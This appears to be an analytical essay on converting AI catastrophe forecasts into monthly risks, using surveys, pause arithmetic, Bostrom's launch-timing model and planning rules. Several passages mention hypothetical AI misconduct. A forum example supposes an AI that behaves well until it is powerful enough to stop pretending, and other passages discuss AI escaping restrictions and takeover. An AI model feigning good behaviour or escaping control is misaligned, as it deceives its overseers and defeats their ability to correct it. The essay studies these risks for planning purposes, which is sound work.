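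Forecasters disagree about how long the delay might be. In the older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. McAleese gives the median answers as a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. A catastrophe that required superintelligence could therefore come decades after high-level machine intelligence. A forecaster who defines arrival as high-level machine intelligence needs to allow for a long delay, but one who defines it as AI able to take over may need hardly any.

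A survey after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides indirect evidence about how soon catastrophe might follow AGI. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 1% and 3%, which puts two thirds of the risk after 2100. The experts gave 6% and 7%, so they expected most of the risk to fall before 2100. These estimates cover extinction from any cause, and some of the later risk may have nothing to do with AI.

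### Danger that passes and danger that persists

A forum argument about an imaginary AI called SketchyBot shows how easily a monthly risk can mislead after arrival. Its author had once claimed that if running the AI for a month had a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years would have a 95% chance:

**1 − 0.95^60 = 95%**

He later realised that this holds only if each month is a new, independent gamble. The 5% might instead be the chance that SketchyBot was built with dangerous goals. In that case the total risk is 5% however long SketchyBot runs, and nearly all of it may come on the first day. He called surviving that day "nontrivial" but not strong evidence that the AI is safe, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

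A commenter who had worked in site reliability, keeping computer services running, compared this to releasing new software, where most failures come soon after launch. The author still gave a lot of weight to the possibility that an AI that is safe at first has a roughly constant chance of turning dangerous for as long as it runs, for example by escaping its restrictions or having a new insight about the world.

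The table compares three versions of the running example with uniform arrival. In the last column, every month after arrival has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, which adds up to about 11% over ten years.

| Monthly catastrophe probability, judged from today | At once, 10% danger | Within 24 months, 10% danger | Persistent, 0.1% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0.083% | 0.002% | 0.0004% |
| Month 12 | 0.083% | 0.040% | 0.010% |
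| Month 60 | 0.083% | 0.083% | 0.048% |
| Month 120 | 0.083% | 0.083% | 0.094% |
| Month 132 | 0% | 0.043% | 0.093% |
| Month 240 | 0% | 0% | 0.084% |

With a persistent danger, the risk next month is only 1/200 of that in the first column, but the monthly risk hardly declines after arrival becomes certain. Fifty years after arrival, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 45%. A forecaster who believes in a persistent danger therefore needs to say what period a conditional catastrophe risk covers, and should also say what might end the danger, such as a method for making AI reliably safe.

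Some dangerous systems would probably fail early, and others only when they encounter a situation nobody tested. Each new model also brings a new period of early risk, so a company that releases one every few months may never reach the later period of lower risk implied by the comparison with software.

### Catastrophes that need no transformative AI

Forecasters have to add the risk from weaker systems to M(t) as a separate term. Participants in a workshop on modelling AI risk suggested that an AI with little understanding of its own situation could take a single very dangerous action, such as designing a biological weapon. They also considered disasters with no single culprit, in which rapid technological and social change gets out of control.

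Even a small extra term can make up most of the near-term risk. The lognormal with σ = 1 gives next month a catastrophe probability of 0.0002%. If weaker systems carried a risk of 0.001% (1 in 100,000) a month, they would account for five sixths of the total. The same risk would add little to the uniform distribution's 0.083%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked separately for the chance that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than 10% of humanity, the chance that AI would directly cause one, and the chance of a smaller disaster involving AI. Separating the causes matters because a pandemic that a person starts with an AI's help could count as an AI catastrophe, a biological one or both.

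### If alignment might come first

A race between two events can also make the danger fall over time. A modeller with experience in health economics developed this idea in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. He started from Carlsmith's model, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps that lead to catastrophe, such as people being able to build powerful planning systems and those systems seeking power in harmful ways. He compared the model to a hurdles race with only one runner, in which humanity loses if the runner clears every hurdle, however long that takes.

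His own version is a race between three events. One is a catastrophe from an AI that escapes human control. Another is any other catastrophe, including a pandemic, a permanent dictatorship or people deliberately using AI to kill. The third is alignment, which he defined as a solution that reduces the risk of losing control of AI to zero. A computer simulates the race thousands of times and records which event happens first.

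The inputs came from a 2022 survey he ran among people concerned about AI risk. On average they gave a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if AI was invented, including 9.7 points for an AI escaping control. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for alignment was 2060. A model that used only those medians would always put alignment a few years after catastrophe, but about 20% of the answers put it before. The simulation drew dates from the whole range of answers, so alignment came first in some runs, and the risk from an AI escaping control fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

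The overall gain in safety is smaller than that, because in some of the cases where an uncontrolled AI no longer came first, nuclear war, dictatorship or another disaster did. He also tested different dates for the invention of AI and found that moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of losing control. Each year of delay added only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, a tenth of the yearly gain McAleese had guessed.

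The modeller acknowledged that alignment might come in many partial steps instead of one complete solution, and that progress on it might depend on money or expertise more than on time. He also acknowledged that some survey questions were ambiguous, and that he had assumed respondents who gave no date for alignment considered it impossible. He thought his model suited questions with a deadline but didn't claim that it was better than Carlsmith's in general.

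Someone who gives a 17.8% chance of catastrophe may already have allowed for the possibility that researchers solve alignment in time. Reducing that figure by modeling a race between alignment research and the arrival of transformative AI would then count the same possibility twice. The full reduction is justified only if people gave their estimates assuming that alignment remained unsolved.

To apply this idea to a monthly estimate, suppose the 10% danger in the running example holds only while alignment is unsolved, and researchers have a constant chance each month of solving it, with a median time to solution of 120 months. The danger is then 10% multiplied by the chance that alignment is still unsolved when transformative AI arrives. With uniform arrival, the monthly catastrophe probability falls from 0.083% in month 1 to 0.059% in month 60 and 0.042% in month 120. The ten-year total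 is 7.2% instead of 10%, a reduction close to the one in the simulation, but next month's risk hardly changes.

### Forecasts of catastrophe by date

A forecast that gives the probability of an AI catastrophe by each of several dates already includes the arrival distribution, the danger and the delay between arrival and catastrophe. Subtracting each date's probability from the next date's gives the catastrophe risk for the period between them.

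Many well-known estimates don't allow this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent experts' figures, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that many of them lack a time frame and use different definitions of "doom". The 46% it lists for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 22% for AI taking over and 20% for most humans dying within those ten years. Because the ten years start when powerful AI arrives, converting such figures into a calendar forecast still requires an arrival distribution and the convolution formula.

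The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did ask about fixed dates. From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters discussed the questions in teams, revised their answers and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar reports these medians:

| AI causes | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
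| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Extinction here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, so a takeover that kills nobody doesn't count. The next table converts the figures into average monthly risks, counting from November 2022 and treating each date as the end of that year.

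| AI causes | Forecasters | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 1 in 98 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Extinction | AI experts | 1 in 490,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 8,600 |

The experts' estimate of the monthly risk of extinction is highest between 2031 and 2050, while the superforecasters' estimate keeps rising after 2050. These estimates are all far below the running example's 1 in 1,200, partly because these forecasters expect most of the danger to come much later and partly because the running example also includes permanent loss of control.

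It isn't clear which group to trust. Superforecasters have mostly proved themselves on short-term political and economic questions. For the later dates, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower risks, but this may show only that they knew the other participants well. One participant later complained that some people had put a higher probability on an event by 2030 than on the same event by 2050. Subtracting their 2030 answer from their 2050 answer would give a negative risk for the years in between.

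The forecasts also depend strongly on AGI arriving. Among superforecasters who answered the later survey, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, but only to 3% when the survey defined the milestone as a year of economic growth above 15%. Forecasters have moved their AGI dates closer since 2022, so the same people would probably give higher near-term risks now than they did in the tournament.

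Later work has found disagreements just as large. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Switching between the arrival distributions discussed earlier would change the total risk by 2100 far less, although it can change next month's risk by a comparable factor.

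In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Spread evenly over that period, this is 0.028% a month. Their median date for AGI was 2033. If half of the 25% falls before the end of that year, the average until then is 0.13% a month, nearly five times as high. Most of the attendees work on reducing such risks, so they are not a neutral sample, and the question also covered causes other than AI.

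Regulators in other fields often use a window of about five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would normally require action to reduce it. At a constant hazard, that threshold is 0.18% a month. The running example's 5% over five years is half the threshold. A forecaster who raised the conditional catastrophe risk from 10% to 20% would reach the threshold without changing any arrival dates.

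## Using monthly risk in decisions

One use for a monthly risk estimate is to work out how much it is worth to finish a protective measure sooner. Suppose a measure, such as a reliable test for dangerous AI, halves the conditional catastrophe risk in the running example from 10% to 5%. It helps only if transformative AI arrives after the measure is ready. Finishing it at month 24 instead of month 36 therefore matters only if AI arrives in the twelve months between:

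**benefit of finishing earlier = arrival probability in the months gained × risk removed**

The lognormal with σ = 1 puts 12.5% of the arrival probability in those months, so the benefit is 12.5% × 5%, or 0.62 percentage points. The uniform distribution puts 10% there, which gives 0.50 points. The table shows the benefit, in percentage points, of gaining a year at different dates. The last column uses the left-skewed distribution that rises in a straight line and ends in month 85.

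| Measure ready at | Uniform | Constant hazard | Lognormal | Left-skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12, not 24 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Month 24, not 36 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Month 60, not 72 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| Month 108, not 120 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0 |

Someone who believes the uniform distribution should value a year gained equally at any point in the decade, but under the lognormal distribution, a year gained early is worth almost four times as much as one gained at the end.

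These figures apply to a decision made today. If the money for a late speed-up can wait until month 96, and AI still hasn't arrived by then, gaining the last year is worth 0.54 points under the lognormal distribution and 2.5 points under the uniform. Keeping the option to pay later is often better than paying for the speed-up now.

### A plan that might take 40 years

Few people know how long a protective plan will take. Benson-Tilsen, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), handles this by averaging over the possible lengths. If the plan takes T years and F is the cumulative probability that AGI has destroyed the world, then:

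**benefit of starting in year s₁ instead of s₂ = average over T of [F(T + s₂) − F(T + s₁)]**

His rule of thumb is that starting n years sooner lowers the chance of ruin by about n/2 or n/3 percentage points. In the model, the plan's progress and the date of ruin are independent, and AGI would certainly destroy the world without the plan. Anyone who thinks the world might survive anyway should scale the results down.

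In his simplest case, which he calls implausible, ruin has a 1% chance of happening in each of the next 100 years. Each year of head start then lowers the chance of ruin by about one percentage point, multiplied by the chance that the plan takes less than a century.

His more realistic case is a plan to make people more intelligent and have them solve AI alignment. They have no chance of success for the first 20 years. They then work through ten stages, one after another, each lasting two years on average, so the total time for the stages follows an Erlang distribution (a gamma distribution with a whole number of stages). The whole plan takes 40 years on average. The chance of ruin is a constant 5% a year, or 0.43% a month.

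| Start the plan in | Instead of | Reduction in the chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 2.3 points |
| 5 years | 15 years | 4.2 points |
| 10 years | 15 years | 1.8 points |
| 10 years | 20 years | 3.2 points |

Starting earlier has small benefits because the plan would probably finish too late anyway. If it began today, it would have only a 13.5% chance of finishing before ruin, and every five years of waiting cuts that chance by 23%. Starting in 10 years rather than 15 raises the chance by 1.8 percentage points. With a lower annual risk of 3%, the plan is more likely to finish in time, and the same change raises the chance by 3.1 points.

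Benson-Tilsen concedes that it is arguably optimistic to assume such a group would very likely succeed within 50 years, and that some people may doubt anyone could speed up the plan by five or ten years.

The model gives much smaller benefits for the running example. With a constant hazard and a median of five years, the plan has about a 0.5% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. Starting in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the total risk by 0.014 percentage points, even if the plan removes the whole 10% danger. With the lognormal, the reduction is 0.037 percentage points, because transformative AI is more likely to arrive in the decades when the plan might be ready. Whether a 40-year plan is worth starting therefore depends largely on how much probability the forecaster gives to transformative AI arriving decades from now.

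### Why a month's delay doesn't remove a month's risk

Suppose a pause moves every possible arrival date back by one month. In the uniform version of the running example, the catastrophe risk over the first 60 months falls from 5% to 4.92%. The missing 0.08 points haven't gone away, because the distribution now runs to month 121. The total risk is still 10%. It falls only if AI is less dangerous when it arrives:

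**reduction in total risk = chance that AI ever arrives × fall in danger during the delay**

If the danger falls by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guesses, a month's delay reduces the total risk by 0.083 points. This matches the monthly probability of catastrophe under the uniform distribution, but only by coincidence. In the simulated race between alignment and catastrophe, each year of delay reduced the risk by about 0.1 points, or 0.008 points a month. If the danger doesn't fall at all, delay doesn't reduce the total risk, however high next month's risk may be.

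The benefit of finishing a protective measure sooner depends on how likely AI is to arrive in the months gained, while the benefit of a pause depends on how much safety improves during it. A pause therefore achieves little if safety researchers also stop work, unless it might become permanent. If a pause raised the chance that AI never arrives by one percentage point, it would lower the total risk by a further 0.1 points.

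Delay also matters to someone who cares about a fixed period, such as their own remaining life. Postponing a catastrophe by a year gives everyone another year, but postponing the benefits of AI means some people die before receiving them.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long it is worth waiting before building superintelligence. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually do so anyway. He thinks this comparison is better than the one some writers make to Russian roulette, where a player can avoid all the danger by refusing to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure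 disease and ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 97%**

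The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

A second model allows waiting while researchers make AI safer. The danger starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The waiting time that maximises life expectancy is:

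**t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. If the danger starts at 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if research cuts it by about a fifth or more each year. The best delay is 19 months if research halves the danger each year, but 12 months if research cuts it by 90% each year, because most of the danger is then soon gone. If the danger starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best delay is more than nine years.

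The formula can also be applied to a single month of waiting, during which the average person has a 0.21% chance of dying. If launching now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, waiting a month is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.18 percentage points. McAleese's guess of one point a year is about 0.08 points a month, less than half of what is needed, so on these assumptions launching at once is the better choice under the model.

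Bostrom then adds several complications. Valuing future years 3% less for each year of delay favours a later launch, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life. Assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good favours an earlier one, as does giving priority to the worst off, because old and sick people have less time to wait.

A more important refinement separates the time until AGI is technically possible from any pause before its full deployment. Bostrom summarises his advice for these two stages as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. The best pause in this version often comes at that stage and lasts a few months or years. If researchers can also test the system, the best policy is to leave the launch date open,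 launching early if the tests go well and waiting if they go badly.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, push work into military or secret programmes, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, leading to a dangerous burst of AI progress afterwards. He says his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he recommends not fixating on the specific numbers.

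### Objections to counting only people alive today

In his paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, considering only the interests of people who already exist. If everyone dies, his model counts the years those people lose but gives no value to the generations who would have followed.

In the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic argued that this assumption decides the answer in advance. The critic said that if humanity may gamble almost anything on longer lives for the present generation, and only AI can provide them, then it should obviously gamble on AI. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the assumption is correct, but sees it as one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that he has written earlier papers from the opposite perspective. He also argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. The critic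 answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

A small concern for the future can reverse the model's recommendation. If the danger is 10% and falls by one percentage point a year, waiting becomes worthwhile for anyone who values humanity's survival beyond the present generation at least 1.2 times as much as 1,400 more years of life for everyone now alive. Many people who worry about extinction would put the ratio far higher.

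Another objection is that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may want their children to have good lives, the world to continue, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom's paper argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since people who want more time for their grandchildren's sake also have parents who would benefit from an early launch. That reply doesn't address a wish for humanity to continue.

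In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission more noticeable, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission.

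Other critics objected that the model leaves out the possibility that AI might leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The model also treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better for people alive today.

A more general objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. Suppose parents can have a child whose life will be barely good, or wait and have a different child whose life will be wonderful. On some person-affecting views, having the first child wrongs nobody, because that child would otherwise never have existed. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, a growing number of philosophers accept this conclusion, and others have developed versions of these views that avoid it. So the problem doesn't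 refute Bostrom's stance outright.

The paper establishes that waiting has a downside, which a calculation of AI risk alone leaves out. Its recommended dates are much less well supported, because they depend on the extra 1,360 years and on ignoring everyone not yet born.

### Which dates to plan for

People working on AI safety have to choose between projects that produce results within months and projects that take years. Ord argues that they should prepare for a wide range of arrival dates for transformative AI. He recommends hedging against early arrival by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little, while specialists in AI risk may already hedge too much.

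His example of a slow project is a book that needs about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. A new research field or organisation can also take years to establish and then grow far beyond its original size. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for when AI might arrive.

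A commenter agreed with Ord's broad distribution but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. His main reason was leverage, the amount of good a given effort can do. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will probably be greater, and planners will know more about the world it arrives in. He also thought that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, and that this tends to be less true the other way around. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

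Two other researchers offered a partial counterargument after comparing the full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, because a very early arrival makes it more likely that a few people seize power and waste the opportunity. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. They thought experienced researchers who could start immediately might well achieve that larger reduction, but that funders should focus on dates nearer 2035 because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. These estimates were rough, and the researchers described some of their inputs as illegible guesses.

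Funders also disagree about whether to save. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that donors could achieve more by waiting until AI can fully replace human researchers. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* replies that people should spend while they still have some control over AI, and that giving now creates more good projects to fund in the next one to five years.

If money would be useless after transformative AI arrives, the hazard gives a simple test of whether to save or spend. Suppose a fund grows by 20% a year. With a constant hazard of 12.9% a year, the expected amount still usable after a year is 1.20 × 0.871, or 1.05 times today's sum, so saving is slightly better than spending. Under the uniform distribution, the chance of arrival in year six is 20% if AI hasn't arrived before then, and the multiple falls to 0.96, so spending is better. If MacAskill is right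 that money becomes more useful once AI can do the research, the test understates the case for saving.

### An early percentile as a deadline

Another approach is to pick an early date and plan to finish everything by then. A 2021 forum post started with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2051, and set 2036 as the deadline for having an alignment solution in use. It allowed five years to put the solution into practice, which moved the deadline to 2031. It then halved the remaining time because projects usually overrun, which gave a target of 2026, even though the median date for transformative AI was 30 years away.

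This method guards against treating the median as a deadline, but its result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. The four distributions in the running example have the same median, yet the 10th percentile falls in month 10 under a constant hazard, month 12 under the uniform distribution, month 17 under the lognormal and month 27 under the left-skewed one.

Applying a deadline strictly also rules out useful work. A measure that takes 36 months would miss all four of those deadlines, but under the lognormal it still has a 70% chance of being ready before AI arrives. If it halves the danger, it lowers the total risk by 3.5 percentage points. An early percentile works better as a date for having some protection in place than as a cut-off for starting projects.

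### Probability times the difference one can make

A better rule is to multiply the probability of each possible arrival date by how much a project would reduce the danger if AI arrived then. The sum over all dates is the project's total benefit.

Suppose an organisation can fund only one of two projects. The first is ready in month 6 and lowers the risk by one percentage point. The second isn't ready until month 84 but lowers it by three. The table gives the total reduction in risk, in percentage points.

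| Arrival distribution | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Constant hazard | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| Lognormal | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Left-skewed | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The slow project is the better choice under the constant hazard and the lognormal because both have more than a third of arrivals after month 84, compared with only 2% for the left-skewed distribution.

It is hard to estimate how much difference one can make at each date. One participant in a forum discussion suggested using p(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe if AI arrives at that date. This formula follows if a given amount of effort always shifts the odds of catastrophe by the same proportion. Its value is highest when p is 50% and low when p is near 0% or 100%. The same small effort removes 2.8 times as much risk when p is 50% as when it is 10%, and 25 times as much as when it is 99%.

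If the danger falls from 20% in month 1 to 5% in month 120, p(1 − p) falls from 0.16 to 0.048. A planner should then give month 1 more than three times the weight of month 120, even under a uniform distribution. The formula leaves out how long the work takes, so it applies only to dates after the work is ready.

The person who started that discussion had proposed planning for the futures in which alignment succeeds. She expected that in most of them people would have delayed AGI, so she planned for about 30 years, even though she gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving within 20. The objection to her method is that it gives extra weight to the safest futures, where help is least needed. Also, if a longer wait depends on people delaying AGI, that work has to start before the early dates arrive.

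Another participant warned that people can easily adjust their estimates of leverage until the answer is comfortable. The rule also gives different answers to different people. A researcher who can start tomorrow has more influence than a student if transformative AI arrives early, so the two can sensibly plan for different years even if they agree on the probability of each arrival date.

### A 10% chance of dying within two years

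Near-term risk also affects private decisions about money and work. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (May 2026), Jeff Kaufman explained why he and his wife had given away 81% of their income for the previous year, drawing on their savings. He works on an early warning system for engineered pandemics. He gave about a 10% chance that things would go so badly by 2028 that neither he nor his readers would be there to discuss it, but warned readers not to put much weight on the number.

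A commenter thought 10% was far too high and put the figure below 1%. She pointed out that about 99.3% of American men who turn 40 live for two more years. A 10% risk from AI would therefore make up more than 90% of such a man's total risk of dying in that time. Kaufman accepted this implication.

The monthly figure depends on how the 10% divides among the 24 months.

| Shape over the 24 months | Next month | Month 24 |
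|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| Constant hazard | 0.44% | 0.40% |
| Straight-line rise from zero | 0.02% | 0.82% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1, median month 86 | 0.0004% | 0.73% |

The commenter then asked how the risk would build up until mid-2040. Kaufman's off-the-cuff answer was 10% by mid-2028, 20% by mid-2030, 22% by mid-2032, 24% by mid-2035 and 25% by mid-2040. The commenter wasn't sure whether the total by 2040 should be 10% or 70%, but she thought only a hundredth of the risk would come before mid-2028. The next table scales her forecast to Kaufman's total of 25%, so that the two forecasts differ only in timing.

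| Period, from middle of year to middle of year | Kaufman's monthly risk | Monthly risk with the commenter's timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 0.42% | 0.010% |
| 2028–2030 | 0.42% | 0.042% |
| 2030–2032 | 0.083% | 0.16% |
| 2032–2035 | 0.056% | 0.28% |
| 2035–2040 | 0.017% | 0.17% |

Timing alone makes a fortyfold difference to the risk for the first two years. Kaufman likewise thought that timing explained most of the disagreement.

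Kaufman's 10% risk within two years is hard to reconcile with the running example. If an AI catastrophe requires transformative AI, and the danger on arrival is 10%, then transformative AI would have to be certain to arrive within those two years. If the danger is 50%, there would still have to be a 20% chance of it arriving in that time, and any catastrophe would have to follow immediately. However, Kaufman thinks engineered pandemics make up a large share of the early risk, and AI could help someone start one before it was transformative. His forecast also covers anything that would kill him and his readers, which needn't mean human extinction.

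Reaching mid-2028 without a catastrophe would do little to show which forecast is right. The chance of that outcome is 90% under Kaufman's forecast and more than 99% under the commenter's. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would still give Kaufman's about a 47% chance of being right.

His financial choices are easier to defend than his monthly figure. He reasons that retirement savings will matter little if AI goes very badly or makes everyone rich, and will matter mainly if the world stays fairly normal. That argument depends on the chance of a normal world over several decades, so it would still hold if he were badly wrong about the next two years. The couple also kept enough to live on if he is wrong, with about $1 million left even after paying off their house. Someone without such savings would take a much greater risk by following their example,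 because they would need the money if AI changed little.
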